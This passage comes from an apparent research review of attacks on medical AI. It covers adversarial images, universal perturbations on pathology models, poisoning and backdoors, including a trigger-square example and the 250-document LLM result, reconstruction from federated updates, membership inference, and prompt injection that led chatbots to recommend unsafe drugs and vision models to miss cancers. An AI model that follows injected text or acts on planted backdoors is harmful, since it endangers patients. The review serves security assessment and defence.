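The attacks described so far were all carried out on computer files. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a device that injected the disturbance into an ECG sensor's readings during recording. Over two minutes they made 40 attempts to change the classification of a heartbeat, and between three and five succeeded. This success rate is not directly comparable with that of Han and colleagues, who attacked a different model, but the gap suggests that attacks succeed much less often when they have to work through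 real equipment.

### Attacking a model without seeing it

Few attackers will have the parameters of a hospital's commercial software. A black-box attacker, who can submit images, may be able to estimate the gradient from how the outputs change. A no-box attacker, who cannot submit any, has to make images that fool a substitute model and rely on transfer, where the same images also fool the target.

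The worked example shows why transfer can succeed but is unreliable. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size as the first, but their signs match on only 75% of the pixels. The attack lowers the second model's score on those pixels and raises it on the rest. The net fall is half as large, 0.39 instead of 0.79, so a score that starts at 0.5 stays above zero. If the signs matched on 85% of the pixels, the fall would be about 0.55 and the diagnosis would flip.

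Finlayson and colleagues made their transferred images with a separately trained model. These images severely reduced accuracy on retinal photographs, but the skin model still classified 37.9% of images correctly. Although this was a no-box attack, it assumed that the attacker knew what kind of network the target was. This was a large advantage, because the substitute was also a ResNet-50 trained for the same task. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LatAtk* that attacks designed against a known medical model tend to perform poorly on unknown ones.

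A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many different images. Every attack on the weighted sum is universal, because the best direction to change each pixel depends only on the weights. The same pattern therefore lowers every image's score by 0.79. In a deep network, the best direction varies from image to image, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works well on average. The attacker can do this in advance, then add the pattern to any new patient's image without further computation.

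### One pattern against many pathology models

The strongest recent evidence on both points comes from microscope slides. A foundation model for pathology turns each small square of tissue into a list of numbers, called features. A hospital or company can then train a simple classifier on these features for its own purpose. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked the features.

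They took 900 square images of bowel tissue and one foundation model, UNI2-h, whose parameters they had. They then used a form of PGD to find one pattern that, when added to any of the images, changed the model's features as much as possible. To stop the pattern from depending on the quirks of UNI2-h, they hid a random half of it at each step and ignored part of the gradient. The search took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using 100,000 images instead of 900 did not improve the attack.

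The test was to classify the tissue in new squares as one of nine types. The pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the result of guessing. It also reduced accuracy with models that were not used to make it, from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. On a different set of images, it reduced the accuracy of KimiaNet, a network with an older and quite different design, from 92.8% to 46.9%. Random noise held to the same size limit had a negligible effect on all the foundation models.

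Wang and colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack is when it uses one pattern for all squares. Patterns computed separately for each square reduced accuracy with UNI2-h to zero on those squares, but accuracy was still 95.0% when the same patterns were applied to new squares. Using one pattern for each tissue type reduced accuracy to 29.8% on new squares of that type.

This attacker needed to know much less than the ones in the early experiments. The attacker needed neither the target's parameters nor any queries to it. White-box access to a substitute is easy to get, because UNI2-h and the other six foundation models in the main test are on a public website for sharing models. The attacker also needed a way to alter the images before the target received them.

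However, the budget was 20 grey levels out of 255, compared with one in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues describe the altered squares as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they report "clear visual perturbations" on one outside dataset. In their tests, a larger budget always did more damage and made the changes easier to see.

Identifying the tissue in a small square of a slide also falls short of diagnosing a patient, so Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about a whole slide. Its accuracy in predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps to determine treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy over all the slide-level tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though they had designed the pattern using the same model that SlideChat uses to read images. This fall of five percentage points is weak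 support for their conclusion that errors in individual squares accumulate at the level of the slide, since the same kind of attack lowered UNI2-h's accuracy on single squares by 85 points.

The researchers added the pattern to squares that software had already cut from the slide. In practice, someone tampering with the slide file would also have to know where the software would cut, or find a pattern that works wherever it cuts.

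### Redrawing the X-ray

A pixel budget is mathematically convenient, but attackers don't have to keep to one. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise in response to a written prompt. They compressed a real X-ray, added noise to the compressed version, and had the diffusion model restore it using a prompt that contained a made-up word for the disease. They adjusted how the program converted the prompt into numbers to steer the restored X-ray towards one that the diagnostic model would get wrong.

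The diffusion model may change every pixel, but the result should still look like a chest X-ray because the model has reconstructed one. The redrawn images averaged 0.91 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

The attack reduced the AUC of three networks that detected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung:

| Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
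| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Pal and colleagues present the diffusion attack as the most damaging of those they compared. It did work, but their comparison does not show that it is stronger than a well-run PGD attack. In the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, PGD with full access to the model drove the AUC to zero. Here it barely affected two of the three networks, and did slightly less harm to them than the single step of FGSM. Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step under the same limit on the change to the image, so the PGD attack was probably badly tuned or held to a tighter limit.

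The check by a clinician is more informative. For atelectasis, the clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images. For a second set of models, which looked for 15 diseases at once, it stayed the same for only 73.8%. In the remaining quarter or so, the redrawing may have changed what the X-ray showed, so a different answer from the model is not necessarily a mistake. Some readings could also have changed because doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. Pal and colleagues call for a larger test with several radiologists.

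This was a white-box attack, because the search used the diagnostic model's gradients. Pal and colleagues did not test whether the redrawn X-rays would fool a model the attacker had never seen, and they list this as future work. Their method shows that an attacker who has a model's parameters can fool it with realistic images.

### Are medical images especially vulnerable?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, a claim repeated by Dong and colleagues and Borra and colleagues, among others. The main evidence is that strong attacks on the medical models nearly always succeeded with pixel changes of less than 1/255 of the full intensity range, whereas attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255.

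The two figures measure different things. The figure for photographs comes from another team's experiments with targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to produce one particular wrong answer. With hundreds of categories, that is much harder than producing any wrong answer. The medical attacks were untargeted, so any error counted as a success, and there were only two classes. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that untargeted attacks get easier as the number of classes grows, which would make photographs easier to attack than medical images.

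For more direct evidence, they plotted how fast the loss rose as they added a growing disturbance to several individual images. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. They suggest two causes. One is that medical images contain a lot of fine texture, which may draw the model's attention to areas unrelated to the disease, although they accept that many photographs are just as detailed. The other, which they consider more important, is that networks designed for large collections of photographs are needlessly complex for medical tasks. This is plausible, but they used ResNet-50 for every medical task, so they never tested whether a smaller network would have been harder to fool.

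A fair comparison of medical images and photographs would use the same network, number of classes, attack and limit on the size of the change, with models that were equally accurate before the attack. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports only the conclusion that undefended medical models fail under tiny white-box changes, as models for photographs also do. Nobody has established that medical models fail more easily.

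Ma and colleagues found that alterations were easier to detect in medical images than in photographs. They trained simple detectors on the network's internal features to tell altered images from clean ones. The best type reached an AUC above 0.99 against all four attacks on all three medical tasks, while similar detectors for photographs often stayed below 0.80 against some attacks. The likely reason is that the attacks disturbed areas far from the lesion, which the network would normally have ignored, so the features of an altered image stood out. Wang and colleagues' detector for their universal pattern caught 99.7% of the altered squares and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones, which would mean about 130 false alarms on a slide cut into 10,000 squares.

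The attacks used to test these detectors were not designed to evade them. Ma and colleagues expected that an attack confined to the diseased area would be harder to detect, and Li and colleagues have since built one. Their program outlines the lesion, then alters only the pixels inside it. They report that, in tests on skin and retinal images, the attack was less conspicuous than earlier ones and transferred better to models unknown to the attacker.

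Finlayson and colleagues gave other reasons to expect medical systems to be vulnerable, mainly to do with how people make and use the images. Hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposures, so an attack does not have to work across different angles and lighting, as it would on a road sign. Experts often disagree about borderline cases, which makes a wrong answer there hard to recognise. Developers also tend to adapt the same few public networks, so an attack designed for one system is more likely to work on another.

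The pathology experiments support the last of these. The universal pattern contained dark specks that looked like scattered cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues think it transferred so well partly because all the foundation models had learned to rely on nuclei, as pathologists do. If they are right, buying a second model from another company would be a poor safeguard, because both models would depend on the same features of the tissue.

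## How can training data be corrupted or exposed?

A poisoning attack corrupts the examples a model learns from, which changes the model itself, unlike an evasion attack. The attacker could be a hospital employee who labels scans, or a stranger who puts false articles on a website that a developer later copies.

Training data can also leak. A trained model contains traces of the records used to train it, and so do the messages hospitals exchange while training a model together. Someone with access to the model or the messages may be able to learn about the patients.

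### Degrading a model or planting a backdoor

The cruder kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. For example, an attacker might swap the labels on a large share of the X-rays, marking collapsed lungs as normal and healthy ones as collapsed. This has a similar effect to accidental label errors, and the developer will probably notice because accuracy on the test cases falls.

A backdoor is wrong behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose an attacker takes 250 X-rays that show a pneumothorax, adds a small white square to the corner of each, and labels them "normal". The model also learns what a pneumothorax looks like from thousands of correctly labelled X-rays. It can fit both sets by learning that the square means "normal". The attacker can then hide a pneumothorax on a new X-ray by adding the square.

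A backdoor may not show up in ordinary test accuracy. If the trigger is a white square and none of the 10,000 X-rays in a test set has one, a model with the backdoor can score as well as one without it. The trigger could also be a natural feature, such as one shared by a small group of patients. Some test cases would then contain it, but if the model got 50 of them wrong, its accuracy on the 10,000 would fall by only half a percentage point.

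### How few poisoned cases are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make very large datasets hard to poison. They studied language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and trained 72 of them from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each consisting of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

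With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave an already trained model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, but the rate varied between experiments.

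These experiments show that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. They did not measure how many poisoned medical images an attack would need, and making a model write gibberish is different from making it miss a tumour.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) draws on 41 core studies published between 2019 and 2025. It concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size, and that such attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time.

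The claim about dataset size rests mainly on Souly and colleagues. The other four works the review's introduction cites for it are also general studies of language models and neural networks, not of medical systems. The success rates are harder to trace. The review's table cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a kind of image model introduced in 2020. For joint training by several hospitals, it cites a paper on teaching language models to follow instructions.

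Abtahi and colleagues gave priority to papers that reported reproducible attacks with numerical results, which also limits what the success rates mean. These papers can show that attacks are possible, but not how often an attempt would fail.

### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues then apply these figures to eight invented scenarios and rate their confidence in each:

| Target | What the attacker supplies | Confidence |
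|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector for X-rays | 250–300 images among a million | Medium |
| Language model that advises on treatment | 100–200 feedback examples among 1,000–5,000 | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Fake feedback | Medium |
| Pathology model trained by 20–50 institutions | Corrupted updates from one institution | Medium |
| Software that writes clinical notes | Scripted visits by 200–500 fake patients | Low |
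| Organ allocation system | 500–1,000 altered records among over 100,000 | Low |
| Triage system for intensive care in a crisis | 300–500 altered records | Low |
| Commercial foundation model | 1,000–2,000 samples added at the vendor | Medium |

They give none of the eight scenarios a "high" confidence rating, which they reserve for scenarios that healthcare-relevant experiments directly support. They also state that none of the eight is a documented incident.

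The review is less careful about how long an attack would go unnoticed. According to its methodological note, the estimate of 6 to 12 months for many attacks comes from expert judgement. But the summary of results lists it under "empirical findings", where a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement.

### Poisoned medical text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that put medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001% of the training text, with vaccine misinformation.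 Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles used in the attack cost five dollars to generate.

The misinformation needed no trigger, so it could surface whenever somebody asked about the subject. The standard tests of medical language models still did not identify the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the research team's New York health system. A likely reason is that broad tests contain few questions about any one subject an attacker might choose. The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure is a sensitivity, so it doesn't show how many true statements the checker would also flag.

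The increase in harmful content was modest, and the experiment tested written advice, not scan reading. The experiment matters because corrupting the data cost little and the usual tests did not detect it.

An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need to corrupt the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its parameters. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model therefore has to trust everyone who has handled the file, as well as the people who collected the data.

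### Training together without pooling records

Federated learning lets hospitals train one model together without sharing patient records. A central server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own records and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model, then repeats these steps until the model stops improving.

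In federated learning, the records stay where they are, which reduces the damage from a break-in at the server and avoids some legal obstacles to sharing. But the server can't inspect the data behind an update, which helps a malicious participant.

Consider one parameter and 20 hospitals of equal size. Nineteen of them propose raising the parameter by 0.01. The twentieth wants the average to be −0.05, so it sends −1.19:

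(19 × 0.01 − 1.19) ÷ 20 = −0.05.

One dishonest hospital has outweighed nineteen honest ones. The server could prevent this by taking the median update, which would still be 0.01. But honest hospitals' updates vary because their patients differ, so a careful attacker can keep each false update within the normal range while pushing in the same direction every round. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from earlier security research that robust ways of combining updates are inadequate against such attackers.

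Privacy measures can make the attacker harder to find. Secure aggregation reveals only the combined update to the server. This protects honest hospitals' updates from inspection by the server's operator, but it also prevents the operator from checking each hospital's contribution.

### Rebuilding images from updates

An update can reveal the records behind it. The simple weighted-sum model of an image shows why. Suppose it also adds a constant, *b*, to the score. For a patient who has the disease, the gradients of the loss are

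∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = −(1 − *p*) *x*ᵢ and ∂*L*/∂*b* = −(1 − *p*),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight for pixel *i*, *x*ᵢ is the pixel's brightness and *p* is the probability the model gives. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*ᵢ. Anyone who receives the gradients for a single image can therefore recover every pixel exactly.

In practice, hospitals average the gradients over a batch of images, which mixes the images together. Deep networks also make it harder to reconstruct images from the gradients. A malicious server can get around both obstacles by choosing a network that is easy to reverse and telling the hospitals to train on one image at a time.

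Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, gave a simulated server these powers. They used three collections: 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of the liver. Without added protection, the server rebuilt nearly all the training images almost perfectly. When it had to use the real batch size of 3,328 on the largest collection, it recovered fewer than 5% of the images. They note that a hospital could detect such a server with a simple check of the network the hospital received.

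Model inversion works from a finished model and needs no updates. The aim is to produce an image that resembles the members of a chosen class *c* (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). The attacker searches for the image that the model most confidently assigns to that class. In recent versions, the attacker uses a generator *G*, a network that turns a list of numbers *z* into a realistic picture, and searches for the *z* that maximises the model's confidence in class *c* given *G*(*z*).

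How much model inversion reveals depends on what the model's classes represent. In face recognition each class is a person, so the attack may produce a recognisable face, but in diagnosis a class is usually a disease, so it may produce only a typical picture of pneumonia. There is little medical evidence on this attack. Only two of the 19 attack tests listed in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) used it.

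Language models can expose training data more directly, by repeating passages of it word for word. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. A patient with an unusual history is therefore more exposed than one with a routine complaint.

### Was this patient in the training data?

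Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. The answer may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population, but if it was trained only on cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was used reveals that they have cancer.

A membership inference attack relies on models being slightly more confident about cases they have trained on. The attacker submits a person's record and compares the model's confidence with that of reference models trained on other data. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training set.

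In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured the privacy risk to individual patients. They used seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, heart traces and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then calculated an AUC for each record, which is the probability that a model trained on that record was more confident about it than a model that wasn't. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records.

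Across all patients, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a few patients were highly vulnerable. These patients are easy to miss in an average. If the attack's AUC were 0.99 for 10 patients in 10,000 and 0.5 for the rest, the mean would be 0.5005.

Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with a small network, but about one in ten did with a large vision transformer, which was also much better at diagnosis. The risk differed between groups too. Records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of emergency records as in the whole dataset, and records of Black patients were 31% more common.

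Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models as an outsider might, using one downloaded reference model and no special hardware. The attacks distinguished records in the training set from those outside it with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These figures may overstate the leak because the two groups of records came from different hospitals, and the attacks could have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart.

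*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) compared 10,000 samples from the training and test groups of a model for health records and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This result appears more reassuring, but a comparison of whole groups can miss a few exposed patients.

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have at least part of the person's record. Ziller and colleagues therefore considered it of very little practical relevance and worried more about reconstruction. Knolle and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, take membership inference more seriously. In their tests, some patients remained identifiable when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs, which an employer or insurer might plausibly have. Federated learning does not help, because the attack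 targets the finished model.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by a single record, and let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + *δ*.

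Here *ε* is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget that shares its symbol. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. *δ* allows for a small probability of failure, and researchers usually set it no higher than one divided by the number of records.

With a budget of 1, and ignoring *δ*, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7. A result that has a 1% chance without a patient's record has at most a 2.7% chance with it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient was in the data can become at most 73% sure. With a budget of 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, and the attacker could become up to 99.97% sure.

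The usual method modifies each step of training:

1. Calculate the gradient for each record separately.
2. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no record can have an outsized effect.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise, and divide by the number of records in the batch.
4. Use the result to adjust the parameters.

Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and training must stop when the budget runs out. Making predictions with the finished model doesn't use any more of it.

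The guarantee usually covers each record separately rather than all of a patient's records together. If a patient contributed three X-rays to a model with a budget of 1, the patient's budget is 3, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 20. Knolle and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the risk to patients overall, but because of this effect, some patients' AUCs at a budget of 1 exceeded the limit that the guarantee implied for single records.

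### What it costs in accuracy

Noise protects patients by hiding details of their records, but training depends on some of those details. Ziller and colleagues measured the resulting drop in performance on their three collections. For classification they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for random guesses and 100% for perfect predictions. For outlining organs they used the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline.

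| Task | No privacy | Budget of 1 | Budget of 8 | Budget of a billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CT, MRI and ultrasound images | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Finding skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Outlining the liver | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% |
| Outlining liver tumours | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% |

Privacy protection reduced performance least for the model trained on the largest dataset. Strict protection made the tumour model useless when it was trained on only 131 liver scans. The effect of dataset size matters because, according to Ziller and colleagues, most medical algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

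Their most surprising result is in the last column. A privacy budget of a billion offers essentially no mathematical protection, but the small amount of noise it required stopped the simulated server from rebuilding any image. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. The advice is sensible where adding noise barely reduces accuracy, but the protection holds only against the reconstruction attacks they tried. In their worst-case calculation, an attacker could still recover every image, and such a budget guarantees nothing against membership inference.

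Ziller and colleagues trained every model from scratch. Developers can reduce the loss in performance by starting with a model already trained on other images, as Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) found in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. A privacy budget of at most 1 lowered the average AUC by 17.8 percentage points for models first trained on labelled everyday photographs, but by only 5.1 points, from 87.1% to 82.1%, for models first trained on other chest X-rays. Relaxing the budget to 9 recovered only about one more point.

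The model with that smaller loss had first been trained on 153,255 X-rays without differential privacy, so the guarantee didn't cover the patients in them. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected those patients too, the average AUC at the strict privacy budget was 77.2%, about ten points lower than that of the best model trained without differential privacy.

Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of 74 other medical studies. Performance often remained clinically acceptable with privacy budgets near 10, particularly for images, but fell substantially near 1. It may also fall more for small patient groups, since noise can obscure what a model learns from them. Only five of the studies examined this difference.

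No calculation can settle which privacy budget is right, because choosing one means weighing one patient's privacy against another's diagnosis. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the choice a matter of policy. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports, however, that researchers in federated learning studies usually took the budget from earlier papers or their own experiments and gave little clinical justification.

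Abtahi and colleagues also recommend differential privacy against poisoning because it limits the effect of each record, including false ones. But the formal guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. With 250 poisoned records and a privacy budget of 1, it allows the probability of any outcome to change by a factor of up to *e*^250, or about 10^108, which is too large to be a useful limit. The noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice, but only an experiment with poisoned data could establish that.

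## Do language and multimodal models add new weaknesses?

Large language models generate text in response to text. Vision-language models also accept images, so a single model can take a chest X-ray, the patient's history and a request, and draft a report. Gradient attacks work on vision-language models too, because these models turn pixels into features much as ordinary image models do. But people can also change a model's output just by adding words to its input.

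A language model receives its task as text, in the same input as the patient's history, old reports and any writing on the image. It cannot reliably separate the request from this other material, so text in the material could change its task. This cannot happen with a conventional X-ray classifier, whose developer fixed its single task during training.

Written output is also harder to check. When a classifier misses a nodule, a program can detect the error by comparing the classifier's score with the correct answer. A written report can leave out the nodule, put it in the wrong lung or describe a definite finding as doubtful, and someone has to read the report to find these errors. Researchers often use another language model for this. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), an AI judge scored 18,000 pairs of summaries,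 and the researchers compared its scores with those of two radiologists on 105 cases.

Finally, a hospital that uses a model over the internet may not control when the supplier changes it, and the results of a robustness test apply only to the version tested. The literature searches for the main reviews ended in 2023, so most of the evidence on these models comes from individual studies published since then.

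### Instructions in the data

In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model interprets as instructions instead of data. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish two forms. In a direct injection, the text is part of the user's message. In an indirect injection, it is in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a clinical note from another hospital. Neither form requires access to the model's parameters.

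*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a commercial language model. The team ran each of 12 medical scenarios three times on each of three models, both with and without an attack. In the attacks, software added the attacker's text to the simulated patient's message when the patient asked for treatment. Some texts used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid, while others cited invented research in favour of more dangerous drugs.

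The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without an attack (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite did so in every attacked conversation, and Claude-3-haiku did so in 30 of 36. The unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

The study reports a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36, for the most dangerous scenarios. But its table lists five such scenarios, or 45 conversations. The figures for the two higher levels of harm seem to be swapped, so the correct rate is probably 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

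All three were small, cheap models. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in only one scenario, in which the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attack can therefore work on larger models, but these runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

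No patients or doctors took part, and the models gave treatment advice rather than reading scans. The attacker also needed a way to alter the patient's messages, such as a malicious browser extension. An extension with that much access might also be able to rewrite the model's reply on the patient's screen, which no improvement to the model could prevent.

For an indirect injection, the attacker only has to get a document into the material the model uses. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared indirect and direct injection on 13 openly available language models. The indirect test included at least one poisoned document among the texts supplied to help answer a medical question. Without defences, 53% to 92% of the answers were at least moderately harmful, depending on the model, and 2% to 64% were severely harmful, compared with 64% to 99% under direct injection.

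The results therefore depend heavily on how severe an answer must be to count as harmful. Under indirect injection, Qwen-2.5-32B gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59.4% of cases but severely harmful ones in only 1.6%. All these rates may be too high, because an AI judge scored the answers and Lee, Jang and Choi counted its unusable judgements, about 27% of the total, as unsafe. Their test also gave the model the poisoned document directly, so it does not show how often an attacker could get such a document to the model.

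### Words inside a scan

The added text can also be part of an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients, all with confirmed and clearly visible cancer. There were three each of liver CT, MRI and ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs. The researchers added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put it in the user's message, in the image itself or in another image shown just before. Across 594 attacks, the models missed many more cancers than they did without the instruction:

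| Model (2024 version) | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the text was tiny or almost the same shade as the background. With GPT-4o and Reka Core, such text worked about as well as large, clear text. With Claude 3 Opus, low contrast reduced the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14%. That is lower than the 35% it missed with no attack, which suggests that figures based on 18 patients can be unstable.

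Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. The models also performed poorly even without an attack, missing between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers. The experiment does establish that an attacker can mislead the models with a well-placed sentence, without access to their parameters or any skill in mathematics.

Clusmann and colleagues tried to block the attack by reminding the model to behave ethically and by having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer. Both measures failed on three of the four models, but the ethical reminder cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

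Text can mislead a model even if it was included by accident, as in a study of microscope slides cited in *Coupled or Independent?* (2026).

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to video, using 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. Adding a false statement to the question reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 45%. A false caption shown throughout the clip, styled as the output of another detection system, reduced it to 50%. The accuracy of o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 21% with the statement and to 24% with the caption.

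These additions were mostly false claims about the clip, not orders to the model. A model could correctly treat such a claim as data, rely on it, and miss a polyp. Better separation of instructions from data would therefore not be enough to stop this kind of attack, because the model would also have to check the claim against the clip.

### Altered scans and false reports

Other attacks on vision-language models add no visible words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the background of 1,000 medical images, outside the area that mattered for the diagnosis, by up to 16 grey levels per pixel. They designed the changes using four publicly available models, then tested the images on six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

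An AI judge scored how far each altered image had led the model to a wrong but plausible description. The average score was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for QwenVL, both general-purpose open models, but about 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for MedVLM-R1, a medical model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 both reason in steps before answering, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest makes them more resistant.

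These scores are not error rates, so 0.47 does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro misread 47% of the images. The main comparison also has no score for unaltered images, which would show how many mistakes the models make without an attack. The best evidence that the alterations mattered is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.33 to 0.48 when the limit on them rose from 4 grey levels to 16. The claimed advantage over earlier attacks is less certain because the text and the table disagree. The text gives the best earlier result on GPT-5 as 0.225, on a measure that combines damage with image quality, but the table lists 0.33 for one earlier attack.

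Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, attacked two models that write reports on chest CT scans, making them leave out nodules and other lesions or describe ones that were not there. Such errors could delay a cancer diagnosis or lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The attack altered the text prompt as well as the scan, so it does not show what someone with access only to the image archive could achieve.

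### Does a second kind of data protect the model?

A model that reads both an X-ray and the patient's notes might still get the answer right if an attacker alters only the X-ray. But the attacker could also alter the notes. Whether adding the notes makes the model more or less robust depends on how much weight it gives to each source.

Suppose a system gives a patient with pneumonia an image score of 2 and a text score of 3, and reports disease when the combined score is above zero. An attack on the image lowers its score to −10. If the system adds the scores, the total falls to −7 and it misses the disease. If it gives the image a weight of 0.1 and the text 0.9, the total is 1.7 and it still reports disease. But with those weights, an attack that lowers the text score to −3 would bring the total to −2.5, and the system would miss the disease even with an unaltered image.

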